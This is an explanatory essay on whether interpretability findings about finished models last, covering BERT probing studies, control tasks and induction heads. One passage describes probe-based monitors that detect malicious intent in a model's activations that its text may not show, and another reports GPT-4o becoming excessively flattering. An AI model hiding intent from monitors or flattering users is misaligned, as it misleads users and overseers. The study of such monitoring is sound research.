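# Whether interpreting pretrained models after the fact adds lasting understanding

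## What is claimed about findings on finished models

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how a neural network gets from its input to its output. In most of this work, researchers take a finished model that somebody else trained, record the numbers inside it while it runs, and try to work out which parts do what. AI companies replace their models every few months, and the field disagrees about what the work is worth once a model is replaced. Critics hold that the findings stop applying at that point, or were never sound. Defenders answer that some findings recur in model after model, that methods and ideas stay useful after particular results are outdated, and that knowing what a model is doing today has value even if that knowledge is soon out of date.

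### Basic terms

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part affects the next. A pretrained model has already been trained on a large body of data, so its weights no longer change. Its architecture is the design its builders chose before training, which specifies the operations the network performs and how they connect. Two models can share an architecture and have completely different weights. Most language models since 2018 are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. The parts of an attention layer, called attention heads, move information from one position in a text to another, while feed-forward layers process each position separately.

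Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on. The activations differ from one input to the next. A neuron is one entry in the list. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict some property of the input from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it.

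Researchers test whether the model does use it by changing internal values and observing the output. In an ablation, they remove a value, for example by setting it to zero. If the model then fails at one task but otherwise behaves as before, that value probably matters for the task. In patching, they replace the value with the one from a run on a different input. Experiments like these can together identify a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out one task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a circuit as part of the full graph of a model's computation, in which the nodes are components and the edges are the flow of information between them.

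*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set much of the field's agenda, describes a neuron labelled 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1. The neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these shared some subtle visual trait, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the neuron does respond to unrelated things. This is a component-level finding, meaning that it concerns one named part of one model. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so researchers can't use the label 4e:55 to learn anything about another network, even a second InceptionV1 trained from a different random start.

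Post-hoc interpretation analyzes a model's internals after training, without changing how the model was trained. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, a 2024 paper, contrasts it with the intrinsic paradigm, whose adherents believe that only models designed to be explainable can be explained.

Outsiders do a great deal of post-hoc work because training a large model takes a data centre, while studying a small one takes very little computing power. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined 36 language models on a 2022 Mac laptop. Each had been trained on roughly 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone can do such studies once a developer publishes the weights, but outsiders can study only the models that exist, which, as Trott notes, reflect particular research or commercial interests.

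### The pace of replacement

Anthropic's Claude models show how quickly the models under study are replaced. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and called it the best model in the world for coding, as MacRumors reported in *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.5 With Improved Coding and Agent Capabilities* (2025). On 15 June 2026, Anthropic retired two older models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from its programming interface. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers that every request to them would return an error. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*, and replaced a 5.1 series that was about two months old. Fable's performance also improved substantially, from 56.3% for version 5.1 to 69.9% for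 version 5.2 on the software engineering test FrontierSWE v2, according to Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı*.

Anthropic tells users that it has historically deprecated most models around a year after release. One drawback it lists of retiring models is that researchers lose access to those they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights.

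Withdrawal matters less to most outside researchers, though, because they could never see Claude's activations. They work on models with downloadable weights, which stay available as long as somebody keeps a copy. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is still a standard object of study, but it is doubtful whether researchers can learn much from it about the systems people now use.

### The critique

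Critics often make three complaints together, but each needs a separate answer. The first is that findings describe only one model and lose their value when that model is no longer used. The second is that the methods stop working when the architecture changes. The third and broadest is that nothing found so far has lasted.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit studies cover one model, and often one saved copy of it. That would be fine for describing that model, but Trott argues that the field mostly wants conclusions about a whole class of models.

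*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) warns that circuit descriptions may be specific to one implementation. It reports that models trained from different starting points contained equivalent computations, but in nearly perpendicular directions of their activation spaces, so knowing where a computation lies in one model would be of little use for finding it in another.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) predicts that findings about early input processing will carry over to other models, but that findings about reasoning in the late layers mostly will not. It bases this on CKA, a measure of how similar activations are across models, which runs from 0 (no shared geometry) to 1 (the same geometry). The score is 0.875 in the layers before the model's decision and 0.274 in the layers after it. If the prediction is right, it is bad news, since many of the interesting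 questions are about the late layers. But nobody tested it by moving a circuit from one model to another, and Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found results from such scores to be fragile.

The complaint about methods has a simpler basis, which is that the techniques Barez and colleagues survey were, as they acknowledge, developed almost entirely for transformers. A tool for reading attention patterns doesn't work on a state-space model, which carries forward a running summary of the text and has no standard attention.

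Smaller design changes can matter too. In the older form of attention, every head computes its own keys and values, which determine what it picks up from other positions. Many newer transformers use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that intervening on the most influential head alone flipped 43% to 63% of outputs in models of the older design and 20% in models of the newer one. Searching for a single decisive head therefore reveals less in the newer models. This weaker result does not show that the method is useless, however, and Barez and colleagues list several transformer techniques that researchers have adapted to other architectures with varying success.

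Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a sweeping version of the claim in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They criticize mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into neurons and circuits with known functions. They write that after more than a decade of investment of money and talent, new findings have regularly caused excitement but "none have stood the test of time".

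Hendrycks and Hiscott think this was predictable. Large AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections, and such systems have properties that no component has alone. Meteorologists do not forecast by tracking molecules, and psychologists seldom explain a person's conduct neuron by neuron. The two also argue that an advanced model is too large to summarize faithfully. Its weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph captured what the model does, nobody would have needed so large a model. Whatever the summary leaves out will be mostly edge cases, where the risks tend to be.

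The size argument is strong against anyone who hopes to explain an entire model in a page, but weaker against a circuit analysis, which covers only one small task. Olah and colleagues openly accept that their statements are narrow, because this is what makes them rigorous. They hope that statements about whole-model behaviour can eventually be broken down into statements about circuits, but Hendrycks and Hiscott reject this hope.

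Hendrycks and Hiscott want top-down study instead, particularly representation engineering, which takes patterns of activity across many neurons as its basic unit. Researchers typically run a model on pairs of inputs that differ in some trait such as honesty, average the difference in activations, and add the resulting direction to the model's activations during use to strengthen the trait. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it. He and Hiscott support it by pointing out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers delete entire layers, which suggests that single components explain little.

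But representation engineering is also post-hoc work on finished models. A direction extracted from one model generally has no meaning in another, so it is as specific to that model as a neuron label, although the method for extracting it can be reused. Barez and colleagues also report that such directions often work less well on tasks related to, but different from, the ones used to extract them. The essay's argument is therefore about the right level of description, and it gives little support to the idea that studying finished models is pointless.

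### The replies

The most ambitious reply is universality, the hypothesis that different models trained on similar data learn similar features and circuits. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents something. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every new model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of special importance to society and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer and researchers must learn others anew for each model.

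Olah and colleagues had little evidence of their own, and they called it anecdotal. They found neurons that detect curves, and others that detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four image classifiers of different design: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. Some of these features also appeared in models trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet images. These are simple features from early layers, where agreement between models is least surprising, and the researchers left open whether such agreement is typical.

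Later work has split the hypothesis into two forms. Barez and colleagues call universality weak when models learn the same algorithms but use different internal representations, and strong when the representations also converge. They find decent support for the weak form and much less for the strong. The equivalent computations in nearly perpendicular directions, described above, fit the weak form well. Under weak universality, researchers can expect a new model to solve a problem in a familiar way, but they still have to find where in the model it does so.

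A more modest reply is that the methods remain useful even if the findings don't last. If software can locate a circuit automatically, researchers can run it again on each new model, whether or not last year's result still holds. Trott considers this objection to his own project and partly accepts it, but he answers that a large collection of separate model descriptions would still need a theory of what makes two models alike.

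Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that such research has also influenced the design of later models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus built the best ImageNet classifier of the time with the help of a new method for tracing what an image classifier responds to. Potts also credits analysis of how transformers represent word order with the better encoding schemes that made very long inputs possible. He counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability "in a broad sense". This makes his case easier to make, but a sceptic could accept every example and still doubt the value of circuit studies.

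One argument for studying finished models is that the findings can help monitor them, even if they don't apply to later models. A company that runs a model for a year has reason to know what goes on inside it during that year. Barez and colleagues describe monitors that apply probes to a model's activations while it runs and raise an alarm at signs of malicious intent, which might not show in the text it produces.

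Finally, some researchers value the understanding for its own sake. Olah and colleagues proposed studying networks as a biologist studies an organism, and judging claims about them by whether an experiment could prove them wrong. Potts mentions opportunities for linguistics and cognitive science. He also argues that networks should be easier to understand than cells, which biologists have not given up on, because people designed and built them. But he wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to in AI safety, which much of the field claims as its purpose. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, without using any findings about circuits, as far as the public knows.

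### Ways to fail and things that might last

A finding may fail to last for two reasons. It may have been true of an old model but not hold for a new one, or it may never have been true, and later work exposed the mistake. Researchers can tell which by repeating the test on the original model with better controls. A finding that was true of that model will still hold there. This is one reason access to old models matters, because nobody outside the company can run the check once it has withdrawn the model.

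The five examples that Hendrycks and Hiscott offer look different in this light.

- Saliency maps are pictures of the image regions that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. They barely changed when testers set some of the classifier's layers to random values, so they could not have shown what the classifier had learned.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried a second dataset on the same BERT and the pattern vanished.
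- Feature visualisations, the generated images that excite a neuron, often came out too strange to read, and many neurons responded to several unrelated things.
- In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a months-long effort found components involved in one task, but they did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long learned list, lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

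Some of these claims were wrong from the start, others were too broad, and the complaint about sparse autoencoders is more about usefulness than truth. In no case did a sound result become outdated because a new model was released. The cases raise serious doubts about the field's standards of evidence, but they provide very little evidence about whether good findings go out of date.

It can be hard to tell whether a finding is wrong or too broad. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks that learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues explained in 2023 how the networks did it. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another algorithm. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were partial and fitted them into a wider one. The explanation changed twice, and neither change was due to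 a new architecture.

Whether interpretation adds lasting understanding also depends on which kind of finding is supposed to last. *Zoom In* contains four candidates. One is its description of neuron 4e:55, a component-level finding that applies only to InceptionV1. Another is its claim that curve detectors form in image classifiers generally, which is a regularity, a claim about a whole class of models. Each new model tested can provide evidence for or against it, and a fair test has to include the models where researchers looked for curve detectors and found none.

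The essay's procedure for checking a curve detector is a method. Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron, rotated real images to see when it stopped firing, worked out the algorithm from the weights, and then set weights by hand to build a working copy. They note that the procedure is not specific to curves. A method lasts if it gives correct answers on models it was not built for. If it fails on those models, all the earlier results obtained with it can still be true.

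Of the four kinds of finding, concepts carry over to other models most easily, partly because they have the fewest ways to fail. Olah and colleagues called neurons such as 4e:55 polysemantic, and used the word superposition for the way a network seems to spread one feature across many neurons to save space. Both terms came from work on an image classifier and are now basic vocabulary in research on transformers that process text. But a concept can stay in use for years without anyone settling whether it is right. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons could arise even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own.

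## BERT: what the probing studies of 2018 to 2021 left behind

Google released the language model BERT in autumn 2018. Researchers studied its internals intensively for about three years, and enough time has passed since then to see which of their findings and methods have held up.

BERT is a transformer, but it doesn't write text as a chatbot does. Its developers hid some of the words in each training passage and trained the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether two sentences had appeared next to each other. Users then trained it further for their own tasks, such as answering questions about a document. The base version has 110 million weights and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. A layer's activations for one word, or piece of a word, form a vector, a list of 768 numbers.

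BERT beat earlier systems on many benchmarks, but it was not clear why. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies that tried to find out. It attributes the large number of studies partly to the size of such models, which made it hard to experiment with their training.

### How a probe works

Many of these studies relied on probes. To test whether a model's vectors contain information about parts of speech, for example, researchers take sentences in which linguists have labelled every word, run them through the model without changing its weights, and save each word's vector at one layer. They then train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes Ah + b, where h is the vector, A is a matrix and b is a list of constants. This gives a score for each label, and the probe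 picks the label with the highest score. Finally, the researchers check how often the probe is right on sentences they held back.

Probes for parts of speech often score above 95%, but a probe can score well even if the vector contains nothing about the word's role in the sentence. If the vector merely identifies the word "walk", the probe can memorize that "walk" is a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains.

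*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well a probe can memorize labels. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appeared. Knowing grammar doesn't help with these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. They ran the test on ELMo, a recurrent language model slightly older than BERT. They also built a control for a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on.

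| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Grammatical links | Bilinear (a linear probe for pairs of words) | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

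On parts of speech, the large probe was barely more accurate than the linear one, but it memorized random labels almost as well as it learned real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. When predicting grammatical links between words, the large probe did better on random answers than on real ones.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer. This matters for BERT because the best-known findings about it concern which layers contain which information.

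Control tasks soon drew criticism. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need a baseline but thought this one too artificial. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the control task gave the wrong result. Its new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that random labels can have no counterpart in the model's vectors. But a vector that clearly identifies a word makes any labels assigned by word easier to learn, even random ones.

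### The main findings about BERT

Language software traditionally worked in stages. One program tagged parts of speech, another worked out the grammatical structure, and later ones picked out names, determined who did what to whom (semantic roles), and decided which expressions referred to the same person or thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether this information appears in the same order from BERT's lower layers to its higher ones.

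Tenney and colleagues used eight labelling tasks. In each, the probe received only the vectors for one or two marked parts of a sentence. It might have to label "the Special Olympics" as an event, or predict whether "you" and "Tony" referred to the same person. To locate the information, they gave the probe a weighted average of all the layers, with the weights learned during the probe's training. A high weight suggested that the layer was useful for the task. They also added layers to the probe's input one at a time, starting from the bottom, and recorded how much each one improved its score.

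Tenney and colleagues found that linguistic information appeared across BERT's layers in the traditional order of processing, from parts of speech up to coreference. This became the most quoted result about BERT's layers, though they warned that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the model uses it.

Other researchers looked at individual attention heads. Rogers and colleagues report that Clark and colleagues (2019) and Htut and colleagues (2019) both found heads that linked verbs to their objects more often than a baseline did. The two studies disagreed about subjects, adverbs and adjectives, even though both examined BERT. Clark and colleagues also found one head that could resolve coreference about as well as a system of hand-written rules. Neither team found a head that contained a sentence's whole grammatical structure. Many heads directed most of their attention to punctuation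 and to the markers that BERT's input format places at the start and between sentences. Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) estimated that fewer than half of the heads had a pattern that could potentially be linguistic.

The survey by Rogers and colleagues is useful partly because it reports the probing results alongside tests of BERT's behaviour. Probes found plenty of grammar in BERT's vectors. Yet in one behavioural study, its predictions stayed the same when the experimenter shuffled the words or removed subjects and objects. Probes for names scored well too, but when researchers swapped one name for another in a coreference task, 85% of the predictions changed. Rogers and colleagues thought BERT probably had the grammatical information but did not need it for these tasks.

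An ablation can test that kind of explanation. Elazar and colleagues used one called amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe would read, and found that BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but most of the studies in the survey did not run an ablation.

### Repeating the tests on other models

In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) compared BERT with two close relatives, XLNet, which predicts words in shuffled order, and ELECTRA, which learns to spot words that another network has replaced. All three models had 12 layers and vectors of the same size, which made this a very favourable test of whether BERT's findings carry over to other models.

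Fayyaz and colleagues first found a problem with the learned layer weights. In XLNet, vectors at the input layer have much smaller magnitudes than those in higher layers, so a probe that averages the layers has to give the input layer a large weight just to compensate. An earlier study was therefore probably wrong to conclude from such weights that XLNet relies heavily on its input layer for coreference. The problem is smaller in BERT, where magnitudes are similar across layers, though Fayyaz and colleagues thought that even small differences could affect the results.

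Fayyaz and colleagues switched to a measure that Voita and Titov introduced in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). It is based on how many bits one person would need to send another the correct labels for N words, if both already had the words' vectors. With K possible labels and no help from the vectors, this takes N·log₂K bits. If the vectors predict the labels well, the message can be much shorter. The compression score is N·log₂K divided by the length of the shorter message, so a score of 1 means that the vectors were no help. To estimate the length, Fayyaz and colleagues trained the probe on larger and larger portions of the data and added up its errors on each new portion. A probe that needs many examples before it succeeds gets a lower score, even if it is accurate in the end.

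BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA had similar scores at their best layers. For grammatical links, the scores were 15.25, 14.13 and 16.15 respectively. In all three models, scores generally rose from the bottom layers to a peak somewhere in the middle, then fell towards the end. But the information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later ones in ELECTRA. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that the training task is responsible, because BERT and XLNet must recover the original words at the top, which takes less contextual information than ELECTRA's task of spotting replaced words. A statement about one model, such as "coreference is in layer 9", would not have held for another of the same size and nearly the same design.

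Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) challenged the pipeline account on BERT as well. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, they built a probe that also accounted for a word's position in the sentence, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed. They found regularities stronger than those linked to layer depth, and concluded that depth may not be the best way to explain BERT. The dispute is over whether the 2019 account was ever right about BERT, so a newer model can't settle it.

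Michael Li and Nishant Subramani (2025) ran the widest re-test in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, also titled *Echoes of BERT*. They probed 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 70 times as many weights as BERT's base version. In six languages, they tested for lexical identity, meaning which dictionary word a form belongs to ("walks" and "walked" both belong to "walk"), and for inflection, such as tense or number.

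Lexical identity was easiest to read in the early layers and faded with depth. This agrees with Vulić and colleagues (2020), who found that information about words is concentrated in BERT's lower layers. The pattern has therefore held across seven years of models and a great increase in size. But the probes for lexical identity had selectivity close to zero, so it is hard to tell how much of their accuracy came from memorization.

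A linear probe could read inflection at every layer, in all the languages. This fits less well with the usual summary of the BERT years, which placed word forms in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top, because inflection stays readable in the higher layers too. Li and Subramani also probed copies of two models saved at different stages of training, and found that inflection settled early while lexical identity kept changing.

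Li and Subramani then tried to change the inflection by adding a direction to the vectors. In models that compress their middle-layer vectors into few dimensions, this worked less well in those layers, although probes still predicted the inflection accurately there. They measured the effect with a classifier, not from the text the models produced, so it is unclear whether that text would have changed. Even so, the BERT studies faced the same gap between reading a property and altering it.

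Evidence from two properties of single words reveals little about the full order from parts of speech to coreference. Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, found a broad order of a different kind in four instruction-tuned models. He trained probes to recognize the type of task in a prompt, and in all four models they could recognize some types, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, in earlier layers than others. The models differed in their late layers, and in Mistral-7B the probes became less accurate near the end. The study is small, with 215 prompts divided among 16 categories, and its categories are not those of the pipeline.

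The general finding that information changes with depth has held up fairly well, but the exact layers reported have not. The pattern near the output seems to depend a good deal on the individual model.

### Findings that were wrong from the start

Some findings about BERT failed even when tested on the same model. One case Hendrycks and Hiscott cite is a neuron that lost its apparent meaning when researchers switched datasets. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues reported it in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran sentences through BERT and picked out the ten that activated a chosen neuron most strongly. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels showed people taking out documents or business cards.

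To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, but for only 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences. So the patterns were real, but they weren't evidence that the neuron was special. Each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

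The explanation is mostly geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a new dataset supplies a different cluster. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions along which particular words became steadily more or less common, but many of these trends held within only one dataset. Researchers could have run this check on the day BERT came out, since it required only a second dataset and some random directions.

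Claims about syntax had a similar weakness. One popular probe learns to predict how many steps apart two words are in a sentence's parse tree, the diagram of which word depends on which. Success suggests that the model's vectors contain syntax, but in ordinary text a probe can also predict structure from meaning. If it has learned that dogs chase cats, it can guess how the words in such a sentence connect without using grammar.

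Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed word meaning as a clue. They trained probes on ordinary text, then replaced words in the test sentences with invented ones that had the right grammatical endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and left the parse trees unchanged. If the probes depended only on syntax, the invented words should have made no difference.

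All the scores fell. For one probe, the share of correct links in the tree dropped by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT). With the other probe, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank by 53%, and RoBERTa's by 77%. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that connects each word to its neighbour.

These results undermine the inference from a high probe score on normal text to knowledge of syntax, which was as doubtful in 2019 as it is now. They don't show that BERT lacks knowledge of syntax. On the first probe, BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that used no context. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell add that the drop could be due to a weakness in the probes, which weren't trained on invented words, and that a fair test of BERT would need probes also trained on nonsense sentences.

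### Old weaknesses and reusable methods

A true finding about BERT can mislead readers who take it as a fact about language models in general. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complained that researchers made this mistake especially with failures. In a random sample of ten analysis papers on pretrained models from a major 2021 conference, he found none that examined a model newer than summer 2019 and five that examined only BERT. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. A survey of such literature will compare new systems' successes with old systems' failures.

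His clearest example is a result from 2017, before BERT. Jia and Liang showed that small automatic changes to a reading test could fool the best systems, one of which scored 39 out of 100 on the altered version. BERT later scored 64 and XLNet 69, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. On a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a successor from 2020, reached 96%.

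Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time and that using old models makes it easier to reproduce earlier results. But he points out that DeBERTa and RoBERTa are so similar in design to BERT that researchers could usually have run the same analysis on them unchanged. Repeating a study on one newer model would have taken little extra work and would have shown whether the finding applied only to BERT.

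In his doctoral thesis, *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, Bai Li (2022) cites Bowman and defends probing. He grants that newer models will behave differently in some cases, but argues that the work will stay relevant because its main contribution is its methods rather than its results. As long as new models still pass along layers of vectors, researchers can adapt an existing test with far less effort than it takes to invent one.

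Later work supports him on control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* reused them in 2025, and Barez and colleagues still teach them in their 2026 survey. The most demanding reuse is in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which studies Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as they reason step by step. Its probes predict whether an internal state from that reasoning will lead the model to the right answer when patched into a run where it answers directly. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore built one control with random labels for each position, and another that shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the probes at the layers they focus on beat the shuffled control. These controls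 apply Hewitt and Liang's reasoning about memorized words to position.

Other methods did worse. Learned layer weights gave misleading answers when researchers moved from BERT to XLNet. Inferring what a neuron represents from the sentences that activate it most did not work even on BERT, at least with a single dataset. The syntactic probes measured a mixture of grammar and meaning. Bai Li's defence therefore holds only for some methods. The methods that lasted best were checks on other methods, and researchers had to redesign even those for each new use.

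Bai Li may also have been too modest about results. In one experiment he borrowed a test from psychology in which people sort sixteen sentences into four groups, either by verb ("kicked" with "kicked") or by construction ("kicked the door open" with "sliced the bread apart"). Beginners in English tend to sort by verb, and advanced speakers by construction. Li clustered the models' vectors for such sentences and found the same shift. The model trained on one million words or word pieces grouped by verb, and models trained on more text increasingly grouped by construction. The finding is about how models change with the amount of training text, so replacing any one model doesn't make it obsolete.

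Bai Li himself raises the harder problem, which is that a reused method often gives different answers on different models and nobody can say why. In his experiments, RoBERTa responded to grammatical errors at earlier layers than to errors of meaning, but XLNet did not. The two models differ in their training task and in parts of their design, and nothing in linguistics connects either difference to the result. *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), which reviews 160 studies, still says that little is known about how these models' internal computations help them achieve their results. Bai Li expected progress from training many variants that differ in one respect at a time. His sentence-sorting result is easier to interpret than the one about errors because other researchers had already trained a series of models on different amounts of text.

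## Induction heads: a mechanism found in many transformers

Most of the BERT findings were about what information a layer contains. Work on induction heads instead proposes a procedure that certain attention heads use to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) described these heads in very small transformers. Researchers have since found heads with the same behaviour in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, and Barez and colleagues use them as a case study three times in their 2026 survey. Induction heads are probably the best candidate for a finding about the inside of a language model that has outlasted the model it came from.

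### How the circuit works

Suppose a model has to predict the word that follows "blue cup green hat blue". If the text is repeating, that word is "cup".

An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position, and another called a key at each position it can attend to. It multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The head takes the most information from the positions with the highest totals. In the first layer, the key at "cup" depends on the word "cup" but not on the word before it. A query from the second "blue" can therefore match the first "blue", but it can't identify "cup" as the word that came next.

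Two heads in different layers can solve this together. The earlier one, a previous-token head, copies information about each word to the position after it, so the vector at "cup" now includes information about "blue". The later one, the induction head, computes its keys from this copied information. At the second "blue", its query matches the key at "cup", because "blue" comes just before "cup". The head copies "cup" from that position, which makes the model more likely to predict it. If the current word hasn't occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has little effect.

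Elhage and colleagues worked this out in models with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96 of each. Their one-layer models never developed induction heads, as expected if the circuit needs one head to use another's output. Those models learned cruder rules, in which an earlier word makes certain later words more likely.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account by giving a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The model couldn't rely on anything it had learned about English, but the heads still attended to the token that was due next. They also examined the weights. If the account is right, the matrices that control what an induction head matches and what it copies should both pair each token with itself. They measured this by the extent to which the matrices' eigenvalues were positive, and all the induction heads scored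 near the maximum for both matrices. They weren't sure that eigenvalues were the best measure, but the results agree with those of the random-token test, which is quite different.

### From two layers to forty

In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt to do better at a task, without any change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that most of it, even in large models, comes from induction heads that match similar words as well as identical ones. They tested this idea on 34 transformers, ranging from one layer to 40 layers and 13 billion weights, using copies saved throughout training.

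Olsson and colleagues could not read the procedure from the weights of models with feed-forward layers, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raises that token's predicted probability. Anyone can run this test on any transformer, but a head that passes it may use a different mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the position after it.

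"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. In every model with more than one layer, the improvement between the two points jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. An improvement of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as it does near the start. Induction heads formed in the same period, and neither change happened in one-layer models.

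Two things can happen together without one causing the other, and nearly all these models had seen the same data in the same order. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the design to make induction heads easier to form. They replaced each key k at position j with a blend of it and the key before it:

k_j ← σ(α)·k_j + (1 − σ(α))·k_(j−1)

Here α is a number that each head learns in training, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer can do what normally takes two. One-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier.

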